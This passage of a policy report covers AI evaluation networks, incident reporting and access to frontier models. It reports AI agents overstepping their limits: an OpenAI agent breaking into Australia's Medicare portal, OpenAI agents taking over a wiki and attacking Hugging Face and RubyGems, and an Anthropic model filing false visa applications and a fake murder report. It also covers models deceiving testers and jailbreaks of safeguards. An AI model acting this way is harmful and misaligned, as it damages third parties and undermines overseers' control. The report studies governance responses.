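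*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends openness by default about a test's purpose, method, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. It illustrates why uncertainty matters with a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may not be better.

Evaluators should not publish questions that contain dangerous knowledge or methods that break safeguards. They should also withhold a large share of their test questions, because developers may train on any they find. Trusted governments and the Network's members could see more, and the developer may need full details of the weaknesses. Outsiders cannot repeat a test whose questions are secret, so another institute may be the only body that can check the results independently.

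Britain and the United States have the most sensitive information to protect because both have frontier companies in their jurisdictions. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Lara Thurnherr (2025) argued that it was in the two institutes' own interest to share some kinds of information with the Network, hold back others and decide the rest case by case. Canada's rules sort information by audience, which is easier to apply, but they don't specify who counts as trusted if two members are also competitors.

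France's institute considered what evaluators should do first when money is short. According to UK AISI's summary, it recommends starting with the decision the test should inform and asking which result would change that decision. If no result would, the test can wait. Otherwise, evaluators should run a quick, cheap test and go deeper only where it finds something. This would suit a ministry choosing a chatbot for a health service, but it is riskier for rare dangers, which a few runs will usually miss.

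### From guidance to formal standards

Guidance of this kind is not binding, but it can become the basis for a standard. The American centre's draft on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, shows how this process can begin. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft has three parts, which cover setting objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The centre asked for public comments early in 2026, and by July the Network's document was building on the American text and referring readers to it throughout.

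The United States can shape international practice without a treaty. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the members' February consensus reflected much of the American centre's work. Other members may not mind, since a good draft saves them work, but the country that writes the first draft also chooses which questions it covers.

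Formal international standards take longer, usually about three years at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, are the main bodies, and national standards bodies negotiate and vote on their drafts. An AI safety institute has no vote there and has to work through its country's delegation. At the pace AISI reported for early 2026, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete would double at least seven times in three years.

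Standards bodies could still standardize the parts of testing that change slowly, such as which settings an evaluator must report and how long to keep the records, but they would do better to leave the choice of tests to institutes. The EU has brought some testing requirements into regulation more quickly through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

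In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024), Kristina Fort proposed three models for the institutes' part in standard-setting. In the first, the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration work together. The second includes China alongside the United States and other signatories, and the third is open to all countries. Fort did not regard the models as mutually exclusive.

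The Network is close to the first model. Its members already work together and can agree quickly, but Chinese developers have no reason to adopt methods their government did not help write. The second model would cover nearly all frontier developers with few negotiators, if the two governments could keep trade and politics out of the talks. The third would give a standard the widest acceptance but would be slower. A sensible approach would be for a few institutes to try out a method and take it to ISO once it has worked in several countries.

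### Britain's pacts with Canada and Norway

Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. On 13 October 2026 it renewed a partnership with Canada that dates from May 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will develop compatible security standards, exchange more information, and hold regular discussions on new abilities, risks and test methods. They agreed only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

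The most useful part of the pact may be that the two institutes can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Kenya and Singapore have no such access, so the institutes can exchange findings that would never reach the whole Network. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* also records a $1 million partnership between the two institutes, signed in July 2025, to fund research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

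Norway is not a member of the Network, but it has an agreement with Britain, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 12 November 2026. The British institute and its partner, AI Norway, are to share best practices in testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The ministers committed only to explore this within available resources, and the statement creates no legal obligations. It could still help Norway more than a place at Network meetings would, if British testers explain their methods.

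The voluntary standards that Britain has promised before the G20 meeting in Miami were still in draft on 30 November. They would cover how developers should behave, while the Network's guidance is for outsiders testing models. Canada is likely to support the standards because of its pact with Britain. American support is less certain because the Carolina Principles favour separate rules for each sector.

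### Has the Network become nominal?

The United States helped lead the first exercise, but the 2025 multilingual report does not list the American institute among its participants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), a study of how countries share the work of evaluation, says the institute also missed the third exercise. The study found no Network exercise published after July 2025. This record could suggest that the United States has withdrawn and left the Network largely inactive.

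But the United States never left the Network. Its centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and the centre's draft formed much of the basis for the 2026 guidance. The third exercise also used the centre's version of the Cybench hacking tasks. In July 2026 British and American testers assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, though outside the Network. American aims have changed, however. NIST says the centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", whereas the founding statement referred to benefits for all humanity.

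Nine members completed the third joint exercise, the most ambitious, without the United States, so American absence also cannot explain why the exercises stopped. Since then, the members have focused their joint work on writing, and Singapore and South Korea have built a better test as a pair than the whole group did. Work in pairs is probably easier to organise, but it leaves out members such as Kenya, which depend on others to run the models.

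The Network's 2026 record consists of only a list of agreed points, one guidance document and a handful of essays by members. Little of this work concerns the newest models. Every model named in the joint exercises was one that anyone could download, and only the few institutes that have agreements with developers test unreleased models. No published exercise has checked whether the guidance works. The simplest check would be to repeat the 2024 experiment by having several institutes separately follow the new document to test one current model, then compare their scores before comparing code.

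## How governments learn of AI incidents and warn each other

AI agents have done damage outside the controlled settings where institutes test models. Governments usually learn of such an incident from the company that built the agent, and in much of the world the company decides whether and when to tell them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and Australia's prime minister heard about it three months later.

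### What counts as an AI incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly on whether harm must have happened, and how much. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damaged property. An event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not is a "hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both.

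The EU's AI Act is much narrower. It requires reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The right definition of an incident depends on what the reports are for. A regulator that has to investigate every report will want few of them, whereas a researcher looking for early warning signs will want near misses too. Wei and Heim treat the policy goal as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. The others include who files and receives reports, whether filing is compulsory and whether the reporter stays anonymous.

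Companies also decide for themselves what counts as a reportable incident. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI officials knew but did not disclose it, and the company later said that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models behaving in unexpected or worrying ways. This closes part of the gap in disclosure, but OpenAI's own safety and alignment teams still decide what qualifies for reporting.

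### What a useful report contains

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes a standard set of core information for mandatory reports: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the circumstances. For an AI agent, the technical data would have to include which model it was, what task and tools it had, and which safeguards were off. The government receiving the report also needs to know whether the agent is still active and how it gained access, so that it can fix the same vulnerability in other systems.

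Nobody knows all the details of an incident on the first day, so a bill by the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran would require developers to file a first report within seven days of discovery and supplement it later, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers would have to report a model that tries to evade human oversight even if it harmed nobody.

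### Existing rules and channels

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima Process on advanced AI in 2023. Its code of conduct asks developers to work towards sharing information about incidents. The process also has a voluntary reporting framework, meant to make companies' measures against risk comparable and spread good practice, according to *Common Reporting Framework of AI Incidents*, an entry in the OECD's policy database. Despite its name, the framework covers procedures, so a company's answers show how it would handle an incident but not necessarily whether it has had one.

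The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident and leaves each country to decide how to respond under its own laws. Governments that use this format can combine their records, but nobody is required to use it.

The EU requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

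As of mid-September 2026, no general US federal rule required developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* lists the partial substitutes. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. A model that deceives its testers without leaking data or costing investors money may trigger none of these rules.

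The White House changed its position on 9 October, after Anthropic reported a series of incidents. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them. Claude also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

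The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, then declared that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the damage, calling this a national security duty. However, UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement specified no sanctions and no way to monitor compliance. The administration is relying on other means of pressure, which may be enough, since it used export controls against Anthropic four months earlier.

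Intelligence agencies have their own channels. On 22 June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries jointly warned that frontier AI would transform attack and defence within months (Winnerman, *They Banned the One AI Lab That Told the Truth*). According to Cyber Daily, their advice included patching faster, dealing with outdated systems and rehearsing the response to a breach. The warning was general. Three days earlier, an AI agent had broken into an outdated Australian government system, but none of the agencies could warn of that because OpenAI itself had not noticed the break-in.

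### The Australian case, step by step

OpenAI had asked an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model to research spending on medicine. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

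| Date, Australian time | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a mailbox for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | Security team of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
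| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw and reports to the national cyber centre | The national cyber centre |
| By 19 September | Word reaches the top of government | The responsible minister, the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, speaks to Sam Altman of OpenAI and announces the breach | The public |

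The agent read program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026), Marles also said that the agent had used three other government websites as any member of the public might. Documents tabled later cast doubt on that description of its approach to the health institute.

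News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI recorded the breach after 54 days and first wrote to someone in Australia 29 days later. The remaining 9 days passed within the Australian government. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese objected to both the delay and the choice of a public mailbox.

The email explained how the model had got in and what it had read, and it offered a briefing and evidence. But it went to a mailbox meant for outside researchers who find software flaws, so staff handled it as another flaw to check. The two sides had better contacts, since Marles had met Altman in California in early September, about a week before the email, and Australia already had an AI safety institute. Apparently nobody had agreed whom a company should call when its agent breaks into a government system.

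FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that Albanese also did not know of other cases when he announced the Australian one. The next day, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified dozens of third parties about harmful or unexpected activity by its models. American newspapers named the Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission among those affected, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. Only OpenAI could see that the incidents formed a pattern, because each victim knew only of its own.

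### How the warning would have travelled under each instrument

The table below shows the deadline each instrument would have set if it had been in force in August. Each deadline runs from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have learned of the breach.

| Instrument | Who would have heard, and when | Weak point in this case |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Nobody | Covers procedures |
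| OECD format | Nobody, unless someone chose to file | Sets no deadline; the breach may be only a "hazard" |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office, by 17 August | May not cover an internal model's breach outside Europe |
| US requirement of October | The affected bodies, immediately | Unclear whether foreign bodies count |
| Moran's bill | The US Commerce Department, by 19 August | Canberra would depend on Washington to pass the report on |
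| Five Eyes | Australia's cyber agency, once an ally knew | The ally decides whether to share |
| US–China incident channel | Nobody in Australia | Links only two governments |
| Planned Australian law | The Australian government, "rapidly" | Deadline undecided |

Only the Australian law would clearly have required the report to go to Australia. The European and American rules mainly serve the governments that wrote them, so a foreign victim depends on somebody forwarding the warning. Australia has a good chance of receiving it through the Five Eyes, but Kenya's chance is much poorer because it is outside the alliance.

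None of these rules would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach, because a company can only report what it has noticed. Even with a two-day deadline, the warning would have come on day 56. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of runs, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. To learn of such breaches sooner, governments would need companies to monitor their agents while they work, or at least to search the records promptly.

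On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including that it consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" within a fixed time, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That wording would cover the Medicare breach, even though the breach did little harm. A new regulator could penalise companies that are slow to report incidents. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

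### Emergency contact between states

A government may need to warn another within hours if a runaway AI agent could be mistaken for an attack. Suppose an American company's agent gets into a Chinese power grid's control system. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might prepare to retaliate. American officials could use the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to establish in September to tell them that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

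Nuclear hotlines suggest what such a channel needs. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the next year. They chose written messages because speech is easier to misunderstand, and operators have tested the line constantly since. In 1971 the governments also agreed to notify each other at once of any accident or unauthorised act that could set off a nuclear weapon. Since 1988, risk reduction centres staffed around the clock have handled routine notifications, so the people at both ends are used to hearing from each other.

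The United States and Russia extended this system to cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The message arrived, but Russia denied responsibility, and the channel provided no way to settle who was right. China has sometimes left American calls unanswered when relations were bad. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to the American defence secretary.

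An AI channel would therefore work better between technical duty officers than between leaders, with written messages, regular tests and an agreed list of triggers. Trust is harder to establish, because a state that had ordered an attack would also blame a runaway agent. The sender could include details that the receiver can check, such as the addresses the agent is using and how to block it. Chinese engineers could then stop the intrusion whether or not they believed the explanation.

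A hotline's usefulness also depends on how quickly the company tells its government about an incident. If the White House learns of the intrusion 29 days after the developer does, being able to reach Beijing within a minute helps very little. The American requirement of 9 October may matter more to the US–China channel than anything the two governments have agreed about the channel itself.

### Why companies stay silent, and what might change that

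A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to people who will sue or prosecute it. The Australian review gave companies more reason to fear this by asking the government to consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the heads of AI companies to face criminal liability because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. But the threat of prosecution or fines could make companies slower to report incidents.

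Security concerns justify withholding incident details from the public more than from governments. A published report may reveal a vulnerability to other attackers before the victim has fixed it, and OpenAI withholds the names of affected organisations where necessary to protect them. Governments also withhold information. Australia has not released the full text of its review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Records of an agent's actions can also show a company's rivals how it trains its models.

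Confidential filing solves much of this problem. The victim needs the technical details immediately, and the government needs them soon afterwards to look for patterns, but the public can wait for a summary until the flaw is fixed. Moran's bill includes protections for sensitive information, but it also lets the Commerce Department share reports with law enforcement, which may make companies hesitant to file.

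To address liability, the Australian review looked to the country's cybersecurity law. Its "limited use" rules restrict how officials may use what a company tells the cyber agency about an attack, so that regulators cannot simply turn the report against the company. The review recommended exploring similar protection for developers and others who report AI incidents and near misses. However, Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government's announcement of its planned law did not mention limited-use protection. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

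For decades, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could bar prosecutors from using the report itself but let them use evidence they find elsewhere. It should probably also cover employees, since they may know about incidents their managers have decided not to report.

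### Author's illustration: when does a company report?

Suppose a company loses 10 units in legal claims and bad publicity if it reports an incident, and 30 if it keeps quiet and an outsider finds out. A company that wants only to minimize its expected loss will report if the chance of discovery is above one third (10 ÷ 30).

| Policy | Cost of reporting | Cost if found out | Reports if chance of discovery exceeds |
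|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Protection for reports | 4 | 30 | 13% |
| Fine of 50 for concealment | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Both | 4 | 80 | 5% |

Protection and the fine work about equally well alone and much better together. Outsiders can discover incidents that a company has not disclosed. For example, OpenAI acknowledged several incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them.

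If the fine applies only to incidents a company knows about, the company can avoid it by not looking for them, a side effect the table leaves out. A review like the one that uncovered the Medicare breach would then be a legal risk, and the most careful developer would have the most to report. A reporting law must therefore also require companies to keep records of what agents do and to search those records for incidents.

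OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. They have a commercial reason to want one, since rivals would find it harder to look safer by not reporting intrusions.

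## Who gets access to the strongest models and a share of the benefits

A government that receives a warning about an AI agent can protect itself faster if its own experts have an equally strong model. For most governments that means an American model, and in 2026 the United States twice restricted foreign access to these. In June it barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models, and in September it asked developers to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had tested them. Both restrictions ended within weeks. Access is a longer-term problem in countries where few people can afford the models or where the models work poorly in the local language.

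### The June directive

*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, reports that Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5 to European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, on 2 June 2026. Mythos is very good at finding software flaws, so defenders want it before attackers have something similar. Fable 5, which Anthropic sells for general use, has the same underlying abilities but stronger safeguards.

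Ten days later, Anthropic was ordered to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers, presumably because it could not tell which of them were foreign. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

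Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards with a jailbreak. They cited a method that Amazon had found, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticizes the government's letter for giving no details. The demonstration Anthropic had seen exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The dispute was therefore mostly about the standard for recalling a model. Nobody claimed that Fable could resist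 every attack, and Anthropic argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

Nationality was a poor basis for deciding who could use the models, since the order cut off NATO analysts but not American criminals. The Next Web reported that more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, urged the government to drop the restrictions, which they said hampered the search for software flaws. They considered Anthropic's models only a small advance on rivals such as China's Kimi 2.7, which remained freely available.

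Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. Its institute had tested both models before release, and AISI had announced in April 2024 that the British and American institutes had signed an agreement that included sharing access to models. In the Lords debate, one peer claimed that the institute had found ways round the safeguards, that some of these methods could produce instructions for dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed the testing but did not address the claim.

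### What the G7 settled at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still switched off. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

The Europeans appealed mainly to American interests. President Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could stop working at any moment. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen pointed out that the American and European financial systems are connected. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz argued more broadly that the potential of these technologies "should be available for all countries", as quoted in The National. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports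 that Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

The G7's 2026 talks on AI produced no right of access to the strongest models. In the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the G7 leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". The passage on AI does not cover who may use which model. Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) also found that the talks created no formal institutional arrangements for AI. France had invited the heads of AI companies from across the G7. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) takes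 this as a sign that members other than the United States want both American models and independence from them.

The US government and Anthropic then settled the matter between themselves. In late June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The same phrase had been used at Evian, but here it referred to more than 100 companies and federal agencies in the United States. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised in return to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The allies regained access but had no say in the terms and no assurance that their access would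 last.

The administration also took more control over who gets models early. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a July CNBC report that the government would need to approve Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of partners for their cyber models. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. But a company that had just seen a rival's best models become unavailable may not have felt very free to decline.

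### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, to American organisations only. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the company had left the British institute out of pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, a director of the institute, told a committee of MPs that Anthropic had not singled the institute out, because nobody outside the United States had the model.

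Three weeks later the two companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard.

According to Mint, a senior American official explained that the White House wanted to examine the models and secure American systems before partners received them. The official also said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

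The first reason has some force for a model like Mythos, which may find unrepaired flaws in government systems. It is much weaker for a model that will be sold to the public, because keeping it from British testers for the last few weeks before release does little to protect American systems once anyone can buy it. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or it had allowed sharing once the Americans had finished.

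The British government responded quietly, stressing its close work with Washington and the companies and adding that AI's risks "do not stop at national borders". According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. A public quarrel would have been awkward, since Burnham was at the UN that week proposing a leading role for the institute, and Trump was dismissing worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

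On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He then announced that the institute was testing the latest models and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but this was weak evidence of a reversal because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in December, is better evidence because it covers OpenAI models. OpenAI confirmed that the institute had worked with a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*.

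Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," he said, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The American framework for testing models was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

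### What an institute can do when another state controls access

The British institute is the best-funded body of its kind, but its funding did not protect its access in September. Both the developer and the developer's government can refuse it a model, and a British law that made testing compulsory would bind only the developer. If the US government forbade the testing, an American company would probably obey its own government and, if necessary, not sell the model in Britain. Similarly, the EU's AI Office can demand access to models that companies offer in Europe, but it has little power over models that developers keep out of the European market.

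Delayed access can still harm a country. Suppose attackers will have a model as strong as Mythos six months after its release, and a country needs five months with Mythos to find and repair the worst flaws in its systems. The country can finish in time if an American review delays its access by no more than one month, but a three-month delay would leave some of those flaws open for two months after attackers have such a model.

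*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the attention to frontier access may leave basic weaknesses unaddressed, such as poor login controls, phishing and unchecked software suppliers. Governments can work on these without anybody's permission. The Australian Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June, for example, was an outdated system that could have been replaced without Mythos. But government testers still need access to the next model to find out what it can do.

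### What countries can share, and what it costs them

Early access to Mythos is a remote concern for most of the world. Under benefit sharing, countries without frontier AI receive access to models, computing power, training or gains from AI. These forms of sharing differ considerably in price and in how easily the giver can withdraw them.

| Form of sharing | Main cost to the giver | Main risk to the giver |
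|---|---|---|
| Use of a model online | Computing power for every question | Misuse from abroad, though the giver can close accounts |
| Downloadable weights | Lost sales | Nobody can recall them, and users can strip the safeguards |
| Computing power | Chips, buildings and electricity | A rival may get hold of the chips, or the recipient may use them for weapons |
| Training for people | Teachers and grants | Few security risks; new competitors |
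| Tests in local languages | Native speakers' time | Developers may train on published questions |
| Money | The sum itself | Waste, or spending that mostly returns to the giver's own companies |

Online access is the quickest to provide, but recipients depend on the goodwill of whoever provides it, as Europe did in June. It can also be expensive for people on low incomes. A typical chatbot subscription of $20 a month takes 12% of the income of someone who earns $2,000 a year. Free versions help, though they are usually weaker.

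No government can switch off a model once its weights have been downloaded. This makes downloadable weights attractive to countries that worry about dependence, but it alarms people who worry about misuse. Whoever downloads the weights still needs chips to run the model.

Tests in local languages probably bring the most benefit for the effort. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes shared tests for more than 25 African languages (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). Suppose each language has 1,000 questions and a native speaker needs ten minutes to judge each answer. Checking one model in 25 languages would then take about 4,200 hours, or a little over two person-years of work. But the tests lead to a better model only if the developer acts on the results.

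Governments disagree about which of these forms is fair. According to Global Times, Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and the ability to examine the systems it uses, when he spoke at the UN in September. Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, complained that a few technology companies were racing without ethical limits and bypassing the UN. In their view, a country that only uses foreign models has not received its share, even if many of its people use those models.

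The Trump administration approaches wider access mainly through exports. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to promote packages of American chips, models and software abroad. China has combined open-weight models with training programmes, and in 2024 it promised developing countries ten such programmes by the end of 2025. Both governments have commercial and diplomatic reasons for these offers, which can still be useful to the countries that receive them. But a country that builds its health records around one supplier's models will find it expensive to switch.

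### Schemes and sums

The largest figures in this field are mostly targets.

| Scheme | Sum | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Development, announced at Bletchley in 2023 | £80 million | Research laboratories, skills and language data, mainly in Africa |
| Current AI, launched at the Paris summit in 2025 | $400 million committed; $2.5 billion sought over five years | Public-interest data, tools and models |
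| New Delhi initiatives, 2026 | No common fund | Sharing successful uses of AI, testing tools and principles for wider access |
| UN global fund, as António Guterres proposed in 2026 | $3 billion sought | Skills, data and affordable computing power |
| South Korea's global AI hub | No sum in the September announcement | AI for climate, health and food security |
| Africa AI Fund, proposed in Kigali in 2025 | $60 billion sought | Infrastructure, companies, research and skills |
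| Singapore's language-model programme, begun in 2023 | S$70 million | Models for South-East Asian languages |

The Current AI initiative started with 16% of the money it wanted. The New Delhi summit relied on voluntary sharing, including a "Global AI Impact Commons" through which countries can copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere. Copying an app costs little, but one that advises Indian farmers needs local data and testing before it is much use in Ghana. India's subsidised chips may be a more useful example. Its national AI programme rents out more than 38,000 of them for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour each, though the subsidy is for users in India.

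Even if the UN fund reached its $3 billion target, it would be modest. Divided equally among 130 developing countries, it would give each about $23 million, roughly a quarter of what the British institute spends in a year. That could train many officials and pay for language tests, but it would not buy a competitive data centre. Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced plans in 2025 for 12,000 AI chips in five African countries, at a cost of up to $720 million. A fund this size would be better spent on a few shared regional centres than on a small one for each country.

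President Lee told the UN that South Korea's hub would bring together international organisations, development banks, companies and universities. The banks may matter most, since they can lend far more for power lines and data centres than grants provide.

Africa's difficulty is partly institutional. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. As of 2025, the continent had teams that respond to computer incidents but no dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya belongs to the Network. Segun and colleagues propose an African institute, an early warning system and a yearly forum under the African Union. They also worry about who supplies the infrastructure. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres and American companies are expanding there, so more computing power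 in Africa does not necessarily mean more African control.

The clearest result is in South-East Asia, where Singapore's programme has produced SEA-LION, a family of models that anyone can download and that handle Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and other regional languages. Its developers trained the first versions from scratch but built later ones on models that Meta, Google and Alibaba had published. This is why the programme could achieve so much with S$70 million, but it also means that future versions depend on American and Chinese companies continuing to publish good models. Leaders of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, agreed in October 2025 to set up a regional AI safety network, which could spread the cost of testing such models.

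Sharing can also help governments reach agreement on safety. A country without a frontier developer has little reason to police its DNA suppliers or data centres under rules that other countries wrote. It has more reason if taking part brings computing power or trained staff, and the countries providing that support could withhold it from any country that broke the rules. However, the poorest countries' share of the benefits would then depend on how useful they are to the richest countries.

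### Should middle powers build their own frontier model?

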